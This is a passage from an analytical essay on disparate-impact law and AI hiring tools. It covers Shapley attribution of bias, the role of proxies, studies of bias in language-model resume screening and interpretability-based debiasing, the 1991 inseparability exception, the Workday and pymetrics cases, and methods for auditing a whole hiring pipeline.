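φ(k) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with k) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of features in the set, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those features come before k. The shares always add up to the difference between v with all the features and v with none. With 20 features, a full calculation requires computing the gap for more than a million combinations, so analysts usually estimate the shares from a sample.

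In the certificate example, A adds nothing when it joins first and 20 points when it joins second, so its share is 10. In the example with duplicates, A adds 20 points when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, so its share is again 10. B's share is also 10 in both examples.

| | Gap only when both apply | Duplicate requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from A alone | 0 | 20 |
| Gap from B alone | 0 | 20 |
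| Gap from both | 20 | 20 |
| Shapley share of each | 10 | 10 |
| Gap after removing A | 0 | 20 |
| What ends the gap | Removing either one | Removing both |

An employer that saw only the shares would expect removing A to halve the gap. Removing A would actually eliminate the gap in one case and leave it unchanged in the other.

*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) uses Shapley values both to measure a disparity and to divide it among features. The method gives each feature a positive or negative contribution, depending on whether it widens or narrows the gap, and tests whether the contribution is statistically significant. On a standard set of census income data, most results indicated that age and weekly working hours disadvantaged women, while marital status disadvantaged men.

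They also point out that features with similar contributions can call for different decisions. Reducing the role of a feature that helps both groups, but men more, narrows the gap by lowering both groups' acceptance rates, whereas reducing the role of one that helps men and harms women lowers men's rate and raises women's. The size of the contribution does not distinguish these cases, but their method also reports each group's figures separately.

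The Shapley value is slow to compute and can give too much credit to irrelevant features, so Amri-Jouidel and colleagues compare it with four related formulas and use a majority vote to decide whether a feature contributes to unfairness. The vote makes the result less dependent on one formula, but it cannot distinguish the two cases in the table. All five formulas give equal shares to interchangeable features, and the shares add up to the total, so each formula would assign 10 points to A and 10 to B in both cases.

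### What it means to remove a feature

All these calculations need the gap for a model without some of its features. But a trained model requires a value for every feature, so the analyst has to decide what removing a feature means.

One way to test a feature's effect is ablation, which blanks out or replaces the feature while leaving the model's weights unchanged. Another is retraining, where the developer builds a new model without the feature. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", which produces the screener from data. Ablation tests the screener the employer already has, whereas retraining runs the trainer again and so tests a different screener.

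The choice can reverse the result. Suppose a model gives two points for A and two for B, and passes applicants with four points. A and B are again copies of each other, and 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 have both.

| Treatment of B | Group 1 passing | Group 2 passing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it unchanged | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| Record it as absent for everyone | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Record it as present for everyone | 40% | 20% | 20 |
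| Retrain without it, giving A four points | 40% | 20% | 20 |

Recording B as absent makes B look like the cause of the whole gap, but the gap disappears only because nobody can then reach four points. The test also gives the model applicants who have A without B, a combination that did not appear in its training data. The value substituted for a removed feature is called the baseline, and no baseline is neutral in every case.

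Retraining without a feature avoids impossible applicants, but the new model will compensate by giving more weight to other features. Retraining therefore shows what the employer could use instead, which may not reveal what the feature did in the old model. A vendor's new version can change far more. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models with more than 24,000 paired job postings each. Among OpenAI's models, a 2023 version favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, a 2024 version favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and a 2026 version showed no detectable gap. An explanation of the 2023 model's disparity would have been little help in understanding the later two.

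Kleinberg and colleagues are more optimistic about finding causes. Like Kim and Eisler, they stress that an analyst can rerun an algorithm with altered inputs. The analyst can also examine the developer's choice of target, inputs and training data. They conclude that the analyst can attribute any observed disparity to these components of the design or to disadvantages that arose outside the process.

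They are right that each experiment has a definite answer. But the effects measured separately may not add up to their combined effect, and this is true of design choices as well as features. A better target might help only if the developer also corrects the training data, so testing either change alone would show no benefit. An employer can still use the experiments without assigning each part a share of the gap. In the certificate example, it can learn that dropping A ends the gap, even though no figure for A's share is correct.

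### Proxies for race and sex

Proxies, the features that stand in for race or sex, make attribution harder still. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a simple example. A model gives the protected characteristic a weight of zero but uses another feature from which that characteristic can be calculated, so its predictions still depend on the characteristic. An analyst who checked only the characteristic's own Shapley value could miss this dependence.

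Some proxies are easy to see. According to *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), an Amazon model that became notorious in 2018 gave lower rankings to resumes containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Other proxies may also be legitimately related to the job. Fabris and colleagues note that a reliable commute can affect job satisfaction, but that past discrimination shaped where people live and which areas have good public transport. If a model uses commuting distance, it uses both kinds of information at once, and removing the distance from the model would remove both.

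Several weak proxies can together reveal information that none reveals alone. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 resumes without names for jobs in Singapore. They made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. In one test, they asked Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, to guess each candidate's gender and ethnicity. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

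Languages alone gave an F1 of 0.474 for gender, about the same as no information. Adding activities raised it to 0.774, volunteering to 0.861 and hobbies to 0.980. These gains also depend on the order in which the categories were added. Hobbies added only 0.119 after the other three, but might have added much more if they had come first.

For ethnicity, Tan and colleagues removed the categories in the same order: hobbies, volunteering, activities and finally languages. The F1 stayed near 0.97 until they removed languages, when it fell to 0.130. They concluded that languages dominated the guesses. Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity, but because they remained until the last step, we can't tell from this test whether the other categories also reveal it. The result would be the same if activities were a perfect copy of languages.

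Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested this possibility by giving every resume the same language entry. They wrote 620 versions of resumes for professional jobs in Sydney, varying only a section about community involvement, activities and interests. Nine language models identified the intended ethnic or cultural group 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, and their success ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% when the clues were faintest. The two experiments used different countries, groups and models, so their figures cannot be combined, but together they suggest that an employer could delete the language field and still leave enough information to infer ethnicity.

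A model may recognise a candidate's background without acting on it. When the models in the Sydney experiment scored resumes for a job, the average difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the models also shortlisted everyone, which left no selection gap to measure. Tan and colleagues, however, found that resumes with Chinese or Caucasian markers generally ranked above those with Malay or Indian markers across 18 models. In a separate test where only the stated language differed, the version associated with Chinese candidates won most often in all four models tested.

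Many audits change only the name on a resume, so they miss the effect of proxies. *PopResume* (2026) criticises this method because it breaks the natural links between a protected characteristic and the rest of a person's record. If women in the applicant pool have career breaks more often than men, putting a woman's name on a man's resume will not show how the model treats those breaks.

### The baseline in resume tests

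The choice of baseline also affects experiments with resumes. Tan and colleagues compared each resume with a version without the section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They thought this baseline required the fewest assumptions, because almost any hobby or activity suggests something about a person's background.

Chen and Xiao used the same kind of baseline but added a version with a section that carried no ethnic markers. When models had to choose between a resume with the section and one without it, they picked the one with the section about 65% of the time if the section was unmarked and 59% to 63% of the time, depending on the group, if it had ethnic markers. The same decisions therefore make every group appear to have an advantage over resumes without the section and a disadvantage relative to resumes with an unmarked section.

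The results also depended on which answers the models were allowed to give. When Chen and Xiao forced a choice with an Anglo candidate as the comparison, the results implied an impact ratio of 0.39. The models also tended to choose whichever resume came first. When the instructions allowed a tie, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent disparity disappeared. Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious. That criticism is sound when an audit forces choices that the employer's system does not. But an employer that makes a model pick one of two equal candidates needs to know how the model breaks the tie.

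### Parts inside a language model

In a language model, the interacting parts can include the instructions as well as the resume. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real resumes with names that suggested the candidate's race and gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, the race and gender gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

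In one study, the effects of describing the company and of asking for reasons both depended on the rest of the prompt. When three commercial models answered yes or no, adding a description of the employer, Meta, produced racial gaps of 6% to 9%. Asking for reasons before the answer removed the gaps, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back, even when the models gave reasons. Across the study, racial and gender gaps reached 12%, favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men.

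Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but the gaps persisted after they deleted those phrases. The models' stated reasons did not help identify the cause either. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, changing the candidate's apparent race or gender reversed the decision on 63 resumes, but the model's reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

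The wording of a vacancy can have a similar effect. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models to rate how well jobs suited otherwise identical men and women. Women received lower ratings than men when the postings used achievement-oriented titles and words such as "competitive". Postings that emphasised cooperation partly reversed the difference. The effect of the candidate's sex depended on the posting's wording, so neither fully explains the gap alone.

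Researchers have also tried to find and change the part of a network that represents race or gender. When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people, did the same for texts about white people, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction associated with race. They found a direction for gender the same way. Then, in every layer, they moved each applicant's activations to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction.

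This reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. The choice of baseline again affected the results. Setting the activations along these directions to zero, instead of the midpoint, worked in two models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Even the midpoint method lowered one Gemma-3 model's score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 points.

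These results are the best evidence here that a language model can have a separable part that accounts for much of a disparity. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found less clear-cut results in two smaller models. They searched for a set of directions that would make a model treat an applicant as though the name suggested another race. For Gemma 2B, the most effective set spanned 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions. Averaging the activations within it across races reduced the model's bias by 37% to 57%. The set they found for university admissions also helped with hiring, but it could fail when they changed the format of the prompt or stated race explicitly.

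A difference inside a model may not produce any disparity. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a direction associated with expertise by comparing activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those for sentences by beginners. They then asked models whether to hire candidates for an IT job, using 111 resumes with names that suggested race and gender.

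Pushing the activations towards expertise raised Gemma-2B's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 24.8%. In Gemma-9B, the same push towards expertise left the rate at 78.4%, while the opposite push lowered it to 52.7%. The size of the effect depended on the model and on which way the researchers pushed.

Fuentes and Mueller also found that activations along this direction differed by race and gender, but the models' hiring rates did not differ significantly between the groups. The internal differences may have been too small to change hiring decisions, or other parts of the network may have offset them. With only 111 resumes, the test could also have missed a small gap in hiring rates. Fuentes and Mueller reasonably treat the internal difference as a warning, since it might affect decisions under another prompt, but it is not itself a difference in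 who gets hired.

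## Whether the 1991 exception fits a model that can be re-run

Courts have mostly applied the 1991 exception to managers who weighed several qualities in their heads and recorded only a decision. A trained model likewise combines many features into one score, and those features may have no separate effects on a disparity. The resemblance suggests an argument for treating a model as one practice:

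1. A court may analyse a decision process as one practice if nobody can separate its elements to show which of them causes a disparate impact.
2. A trained model's features are elements of a decision process, and no unique share of the disparity belongs to each.
3. The plaintiff can prove this about the model that rejected her.
4. The court may therefore analyse the model as one practice.

No court appears to have applied the exception to a model that learned its rules from data. The Air Force's ranking program in *Munoz* came close, but people wrote its requirements, and the plaintiffs lost before the exception could affect the outcome. In *Mobley*, Judge Lin let the plaintiff identify the screening tools themselves as the challenged practice.

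Few other cases could have raised the point. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC had never sued over an employer's use of artificial intelligence, although it filed a brief supporting Mobley. Kim and Eisler cite the EEOC's suit against iTutorGroup, which settled for $365,000 in 2023. The company's software automatically rejected applicants because of their age, so the rule had only one criterion and no parts to separate.

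### Whether a feature is an element

It is unclear whether a feature counts as an "element," because Congress did not define the word. Scherer, King and Mrkonich assume in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* that it does. They imagine a model that infers applicants' sex from their height, weight, college and recent clothing purchases. A disparate-impact plaintiff, they write, would have to identify the features responsible unless she proved that they could not be separated.

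She would then have a harder task than the workers in *Griggs* did. Adam Klein, a lawyer who represents workers, suggested to Bloomberg Law that a plaintiff should instead name the entire algorithm as the practice. His approach is better when the employer acts only on the total score, as with a written test.

If a court agrees with Klein, the plaintiff can challenge a model without the exception. If it agrees with Scherer and colleagues, the exception gives her a second way to do so. If the employer insists that she identify a particular feature, she can try to prove that the features are inseparable.

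A plaintiff could not prove for every model that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. In the example with two test scores, the separate effects explained nearly the whole gap at a lenient cutoff but noticeably less at a strict one. The statute sets no threshold for how much of the gap they must explain for the parts to count as separable.

### Re-running and separating

An employer's best argument against applying the exception is that a model can be re-run with one input changed. The exception helped the workers at Lufkin because nobody could do that with a supervisor's past judgment.

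In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues re-ran real hiring models. They studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. The games measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model converted each person's results into a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended people who scored above 0.5.

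Because the same game results always produced the same score, the researchers could calculate how every applicant would have fared at every position, including those they never applied for. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model, though many had received none from the employers they chose. The researchers changed only the model and kept each person's game results fixed. Finding out which game caused a racial gap would instead require changing the game results and running them through the same model.

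The result of any such experiment depends on what the analyst holds fixed. Imagine a model that gives an applicant 30 points for her degree, adds four points for each year of experience and subtracts two for each year of a career break. She has ten years of experience and took a five-year break, so she scores 60, and the cutoff is 75. If we delete the break and leave her experience at ten years, she scores 70 and still fails. If we instead assume she would have worked during those five years, she has 15 years of experience, scores 90 and passes.

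Both calculations are correct. The employer's expert would choose the one that keeps her experience fixed, and her expert would choose the other. A judge could settle the dispute by deciding which comparison matters, because the model is a simple sum of points.

When features interact, changing one input at a time may not identify a single cause, even if the experts agree on that method. The usual legal test of causation is whether the harm would have occurred without the alleged cause. Under that test, a plaintiff challenging the model that required both a certificate and experience could name either requirement, because dropping either one closes the gap. She could prove her case by re-running the model and would not need the exception.

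She would need it for duplicate features, because an employer that dropped them one at a time would conclude that neither caused the disparate impact. Paetzold and Willborn reach almost the opposite result, because they ask whether each requirement would have an impact if the employer used it alone. Their test works for a diploma rule, which an employer could keep while dropping everything else. It works less well for a neural network, because the employer would have to build a new model to use one feature alone.

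An analyst can also drop both duplicates together. If that ends the gap, the pair is separable from the rest of the model, even though the two features are not separable from each other. The plaintiff could then ask the court to treat the pair as one practice and leave the other features out of the case. This uses the exception more narrowly than applying it to the whole model, and the employer would know more precisely what to defend.

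### Models that are hard to explain

Some people argue for the exception because nobody understands how a large network reaches its scores. Scherer and colleagues warn that even the developer may be unable to trace how training produced the network's final settings.

But a process that is hard to explain can still be easy to separate into parts. A network with a billion weights might respond to each feature in nearly the same way whatever the other features are. An analyst could discover this by changing inputs and recording the scores, without understanding the weights. Conversely, a rule that requires both a certificate and experience is easy to understand, but the gap it produces can't be divided between the two requirements.

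Secrecy is a different obstacle. A vendor that refuses to let anyone test its model prevents the plaintiff from separating the features, even though the vendor could separate them itself.

| What prevents the analysis | What would overcome it | Does the exception fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can explain the model's weights | Re-running the model with changed inputs | Not for this reason alone |
| The features' effects depend on one another | Nothing, if the aim is a unique share for each feature | Yes, if the dependence is large |
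| The vendor keeps the model secret | A court order allowing tests | No |
| The employer did not save the model or its records | Nothing after the event | Doubtful, because the employer could have saved them |

A plaintiff therefore needs more than testimony that a model is a black box. Her expert would have to measure the disparity among real applicants, drop the features one at a time and in combination, and show that the separate effects do not account for the total. For a model with 20 features, testing each feature and every pair takes 210 runs. The tests may also undermine her argument by showing that one feature plainly causes the disparity, in which case the plaintiff should name that feature.

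### Separate stages with good records

The exception would matter more in a claim against a whole hiring pipeline, which contains several selections and is harder to describe as one practice. But software usually makes these selections easier to separate. The pymetrics data included the date, score and recommendation for each completed application. An analyst who also has the employer's decisions can calculate separate selection rates for the recommendations and the interviews that followed.

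Shippen (2026), in *Adverse Impact Analysis in Applicant Flow*, argues that employers cannot treat AI as a black box, because it adds new decision points between application and hiring. One can count who continues at each point. A plaintiff who asks a court to ignore such counts will probably lose, as the plaintiff did in the Cintas case, where the company's hiring steps were distinct.

The records are less helpful when one stage changes how another works. This can happen when recruiters see a model's score, when the model learns from recruiters, or when several language models process the same application.

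### Recruiters who see a score

Some employers saw only whether pymetrics recommended an applicant, some saw a rating of red, yellow or green, and others saw five tiers. Positions attracted about 2,400 applications on average, so Bommasani and colleagues treat a negative recommendation as a rejection. That is reasonable if nobody reads the applications pymetrics didn't recommend, but if recruiters read every application and treat the score as advice, the score alone doesn't reject anyone.

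A hypothetical employer shows the difficulty. It tries three ways of choosing whom to interview from similar groups of applicants.

| Who or what decides | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, with a fixed cutoff | 20% | 17% | 3 points |
| Recruiters who cannot see the score | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
| Recruiters who can see the score | 20% | 12% | 8 points |

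The model alone produces a gap of three points and the recruiters alone produce a gap of two, but together they produce a gap of eight. The additional three points can't be attributed to either one alone. Recruiters may excuse a low score when they like a man's resume but take it as confirmation of their doubts about a woman's.

The employer's ordinary records would contain each score and each decision, but not the decision a recruiter would have made without the score. Nobody can find that out afterwards, because the recruiter has already seen the score. This situation is the closest parallel to the supervisors at Lufkin, and the exception fits it well.

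The employer could object that the elements were capable of separation, since it could have hidden the scores for a random selection of vacancies. That experiment is worth running, and its results would be good evidence about similar decisions made at the time. An experiment that begins after the lawsuit is filed is weaker evidence, because the recruiters, the vacancies and the model may all have changed. Recruiters may also read resumes more carefully if they know their employer is defending a discrimination claim.

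### Models that learn from recruiters

Mobley alleged in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that one Workday tool could detect that an employer disfavoured candidates from a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday replied that the tool only connects employers to other companies' software, but offered no evidence of this at the 2025 hearing.

Suppose a model first recommends 30% of men and 30% of women. Recruiters interview 50% of the men it recommends but 40% of the women. The developer then retrains the model on the recruiters' choices, and it learns to reproduce the previous round's impact ratio by using proxies for sex.

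| Round | Model recommends | Recruiters interview, of those recommended | Interviewed, of all applicants | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% of men, 30% of women | 50% and 40% | 15% and 12% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 30% of men, 24% of women | 50% and 40% | 15% and 9.6% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 30% of men, 19.2% of women | 50% and 40% | 15% and 7.7% | 0.51 |

The recruiters behave the same way in every round, yet the overall ratio keeps falling. If each round repeats the pattern, the overall ratio after n rounds is 0.8ⁿ. The model had no disparity until it learned one from the recruiters, but an analyst who looks only at the third round will find a ratio of 0.64 for the model and 0.80 for the recruiters, and will conclude that the model is the larger problem.

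The exception is less useful here than it first appears, because the plaintiff can show that the model selects women at a lower rate in the third round without having to prove where the model acquired that tendency. The stages can be separated to name a practice, even though they influenced one another as they developed. The origin of the tendency matters more to the employer, because a replacement model trained on the same recruiters' choices would develop the same gap.

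A vendor might use that history to blame its customers. Lin thought the parties could use common evidence to show how much of a disparity came from employers' preferences and how much from Workday's own algorithms. This is plausible if Workday has kept the successive models and their training data. Without these, no one can tell from a single round's figures whether the tool picked up its bias from customers or was biased from the start.

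### Agents that pass text to one another

Some employers may use several language-model agents, programs that carry out a task in steps and can use other software. One agent might summarise each resume, another compare the summary with the job description, and a third recommend whom to interview.

Suppose the summarising agent leaves out volunteer work, and the comparing agent gives credit for leadership. If women in the applicant pool more often gained leadership experience as volunteers, the two agents together will lower the women's scores. Neither would do so alone, since a full summary would include the leadership experience, and a comparing agent that ignored leadership would give the same score without it. Even if the employer saved every message between the agents, it would have no selection rate for the summaries, because the summarising agent doesn't reject any applicants.

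An analyst can test such a chain by giving the comparing agent the original resume and recording how the results change. If the agents always run in the same order, the plaintiff can also challenge the chain as one practice, like any other chain of models that ends in a single ranking.

Agents that choose their own steps are harder to analyse. Such a system might check a register of licences for one applicant, ask another for a sample of work, and recommend a third immediately. The employer could have a complete record of each application even though no stage was common to all the applicants. If the employer demanded a selection rate for each stage, the plaintiff could reasonably answer that the process had no common stages to separate. She would still need the final decisions for enough men and women to show a disparity.

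### Access to the evidence

Before a plaintiff can show that an expert cannot separate a model's features, her expert needs enough access to try. The expert needs the version of the model used to assess the plaintiff, the information it received about other applicants, and those applicants' race or sex.

Scherer and colleagues, like Kim and Eisler, think opacity may hurt the employer more than the plaintiff, because the employer would have to justify features it could not interpret. They are probably right about a trial in which both sides have the results, but the Workday plaintiffs have found it much harder to get that far.

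In May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data because of its contract with them. Under that contract, each customer owns its own content (CDF Labor Law, 2026). A year earlier, Lin had noted that the contract allowed disclosure under a court order, and that Workday could see which customers had switched on its AI features. The magistrate judge held that the disclosure clause did not give Workday control of the data.

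The plaintiffs did win one part of the dispute. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge ordered Workday to produce its own EEO-1 reports because Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers. These reports count a company's employees by job category, race and sex. They may help show what Workday knew about possible disparities, but they do not count rejected applicants. A claim based on them alone would have the same weakness as the workforce comparison in *Wards Cove*.

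Workday also kept its bias tests confidential, although it had published a fact sheet mentioning them. The judge held that referring to the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive attorney-client privilege. But a company cannot normally rely on favourable results in court while refusing to disclose the tests that produced them, so Workday may have to run new tests if it wants to prove that a tool causes no disparity.

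Vendors may also claim that their formulas are trade secrets, but this need not prevent an expert from testing whether the features are separable. A judge can allow only the experts access and forbid them to reveal what they learn. The judge in *Munoz* read the formula, but the experts only need to submit changed applications to the right version of the model and record its scores.

Even complete access to a model would not reveal the applicants' race or sex. In the pymetrics data, race was missing for about 60% of applicants and gender for about 52%. Employers decided whether pymetrics could collect this information. Bommasani and colleagues calculated impact ratios for Black applicants at only 772 of 1,746 positions, partly because they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. If applicants who report their race or sex differ from those who do not, the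 ratios will also be inaccurate.

Applicants can no longer expect much help from the government. The EEOC can demand an employer's records when it investigates a complaint, but Lexology Pro's *Uncertain future of disparate impact* reports that the agency closed all its pending disparate-impact charges on 30 September 2025.

*The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (Ajunwa, 2020) proposed two changes to the law. If an employer failed to audit its hiring system and correct any disparate impact, courts would treat the failure as initial evidence of intentional discrimination. Applicants would also gain a right to see the information the system used about them.

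The audit rule would give employers a strong reason to measure disparities, but failing to run an audit is weak evidence of intent, especially for a small employer that relied on a vendor's assurances. A right to see their own files would let applicants find errors such as a missing job, but it would not give them the evidence of how the model treated other people that a disparate-impact claim requires.

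### One respondent and many employers

The exception refers to the decision process of a respondent, in the singular. This causes little trouble when the plaintiff sues one employer, because that employer's process includes the vendor's model, the cutoff and whatever its recruiters do next, even if other companies use the same software.

A claim against the vendor is harder because its customers make part of each decision. The singular wording alone does not settle the question, since under federal law singular words in a statute generally include the plural unless the context suggests otherwise. The plaintiff still has to describe a process that the vendor and its customers share.

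The easy examples in the pymetrics data are the 42 models that Bommasani and colleagues found screening applicants at more than one company. If such a model rejected an applicant at one company, it would also reject them at another, so the model itself can be the shared process. The hard examples are more common. In these, a client chose at least 50 of its current employees as examples of success, and pymetrics trained a model to distinguish their game results from those of random people in its database. Two clients could therefore receive very different models that shared only a training method, which does not accept or reject anyone.

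Courts have also disagreed about how far a vendor is responsible for its customers' decisions. In February 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for CoreLogic, which screens the criminal records of rental applicants. According to *No disparate impact liability against third-party criminal screening company servicing apartment building* (2026), the court held that CoreLogic's supplying a report that highlighted a criminal record did not by itself cause a landlord to deny an application.

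In June, by contrast, Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's employment law. Maatman and colleagues explain that this law makes an agent such as Workday directly liable for its own part in a hiring decision, whether or not its customer is liable.

Neither ruling interprets the 1991 exception. The CoreLogic case arose under the Fair Housing Act, and Lin's ruling on this point concerned state law. Still, the CoreLogic decision will help vendors that only supply information and leave the judgment to the employer, though it will be less helpful to a vendor whose tool ranks applicants or rejects them automatically. If a court accepts that such a vendor takes part in the decision, it can examine the vendor's part of the process without treating thousands of employers as one respondent.

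### Versions that no longer exist

A vendor may also change its model during the case. An analyst can separate successive versions by running each on the same applications or, if the employer recorded which version assessed each applicant, by grouping applicants by version.

Such grouping is impossible if a model adjusts its weights after every decision, because each applicant then faces a slightly different formula, and a formula that has assessed only one person has no selection rate. Saving copies of the model regularly would solve most of this problem, since the analyst could run each copy on a few thousand applications and see when a gap appeared.

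Scherer and colleagues warn that without saved copies, even the employer may be unable to reconstruct the model it used. If the employer rents a language model from another company, the supplier may also withdraw the old version. The employer then couldn't re-run it, even with every resume and instruction saved.

When a model is lost, the recorded scores and decisions can still show whether women passed less often than men, but nobody can test whether a particular feature was responsible. The exception's wording fits a lost model as poorly as it fits other missing records. But an employer that failed to preserve its model and then demanded a separate analysis would be in the same position as Lufkin and should expect a similar response from a court.

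## How to audit a hiring process as a whole

An employer that waits for a lawsuit before measuring its hiring process may find, as Lufkin did, that its records are too incomplete to use. Preparation for a whole-process audit therefore begins before applications arrive. The auditor defines who is an applicant and what it means to be selected, and the employer saves the data needed to compare groups from start to finish.

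### Choosing the decision and the applicants

The audit needs one decision, such as offers for a customer-service job during a given year, and one pool of applicants. An offer is a better endpoint than a first day at work because an applicant who turns down an offer has passed every stage.

The choice of applicant pool can change the impact ratio. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups complete an application, and the employer hires 90 from group 1 and 68 from group 2. The selection rates are 9% and 6.8%, so the impact ratio is 0.76. Another 50 people from group 1 and 150 from group 2 gave up partway through a long online game. If they count as applicants, the ratio falls to 0.69.

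Counting them makes sense if the employer chose the game as a way to screen people. Either way, the auditor should decide whether to count them before seeing the figures. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, mention the danger of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks whichever data or model gives the most flattering result.

Auditors also need a rule for people who apply more than once. The usual significance test treats every application as independent, but someone who applies for five similar vacancies may fail all five for the same reason. Pymetrics, for example, reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, according to Bommasani and colleagues. An auditor can avoid the problem by counting each person once per job.

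### Recording every exit

Each applicant should have a record that runs from the application to the final result, with the date and reason for any exit from the process. The record should include exits that don't look like decisions, such as when a parser fails to read a file or a recruiter fills the interview slots before opening the last 200 resumes on a ranked list. Withdrawals need a separate code.

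The exits and offers should then add up to the number of applicants. If the auditor starts with 1,000 people and can account for only 940, the other 60 may have left at a stage the employer doesn't know it has. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) found that the search platform at Barcelona's public employment agency kept no record of the profiles it left out.

### Freezing the model

During the audit period, the employer should keep the model, its instructions and its cutoff unchanged, or start a new count whenever one of them changes. It should also save a copy of each version, including the resume parser. An auditor can check a copy by running some past applications through it. If the model's outputs are not random and the new scores differ from the recorded ones, the copy is not the version that screened those applicants.

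When a model's outputs are random, the auditor needs both the recorded scores and repeated runs on the same applications. The recorded scores show what happened to the applicants, including the effects of chance, and a court would examine those outcomes. Repeated runs show how the model tends to score each application. If an applicant passes on 14 of 25 runs, the result of any one run depends largely on chance, and the employer may want to have a person review such borderline cases.

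Repeated runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from variation between runs. Scoring the same 50 resumes 1,000 times each gives a precise result for those 50 people, but that result is still a poor guide to the next 50.

### Missing race and sex data

The simplest way to learn applicants' race and sex is to ask them in a voluntary question, with the answers kept from the recruiters and the model. Many applicants will decline to answer. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 published audits of hiring tools and found that 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants. In several audits, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

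They then calculated how much the missing data could matter. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, *s* of whom the employer selected, and another *x* applicants did not give their group. If all of the *x* applicants belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between two limits:

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower limit assumes that the employer rejected all the applicants of unknown group, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. If 100 such people had also applied in the hiring example, group 2's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.70, with group 1's rate held at 9%.

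That range is wide because a reader of a published audit often doesn't know what happened to the applicants with missing data, whereas an employer does. Suppose the employer hired eight of the 100. The ratio is lowest, at 0.64, if all eight came from group 1 and all 92 rejected applicants came from group 2. It is highest, at 0.91, if the reverse is true. The auditor still can't tell whether the process satisfies the four-fifths rule, but can rule out a large advantage for group 2.

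Analysts also fill in missing race data with estimates based on surnames, home neighbourhoods and census figures. These estimates contain errors, and random errors make groups look more alike than they are. If the method misclassifies 20% of each group, the ratio in the example rises from 0.76 to 0.85, and a process that fails the four-fifths rule appears to satisfy it. An auditor who uses estimates should test the method on applicants who stated their race.

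### A three-stage example

The same employer has three stages: knockout questions, a screening model with a cutoff, and interviews.

| Stage | Group 1 | Group 2 | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout questions | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) | 0.94 | 3.4 |
| Screening model | 450 of 900 (50%) | 340 of 850 (40%) | 0.80 | 4.2 |
| Interviews | 90 of 450 (20%) | 68 of 340 (20%) | 1.00 | 0 |
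| Whole process | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | 68 of 1,000 (6.8%) | 0.76 | 1.8 |

No stage has a ratio below 0.8, but the whole process does. The overall ratio is the product of the stage ratios, provided the auditor always divides group 2's rate by group 1's:

0.944 × 0.80 × 1.00 = 0.756

Small disadvantages accumulate when they all affect the same group. Five stages with a ratio of 0.95 each would produce an overall ratio of 0.77.

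The z values follow the opposite pattern. Chance would rarely produce gaps as large as those at the first two stages. The gap for the whole process falls just short of significance, since chance would produce one at least that large about 7% of the time. This is because the employer made only 158 hires, so a few different choices by interviewers could have changed the result noticeably.

A confidence interval makes this clearer than z does. It gives a range of ratios that are reasonably consistent with the data. With h₁ and h₂ as the numbers hired, p₁ and p₂ as the selection rates and R as the impact ratio, the limits of an approximate 95% interval are:

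R × exp(±1.96 × √[(1 − p₁)/h₁ + (1 − p₂)/h₂])

The interval for the whole process runs from 0.56 to 1.02, so the data are consistent with a severe disparity and, barely, with none.

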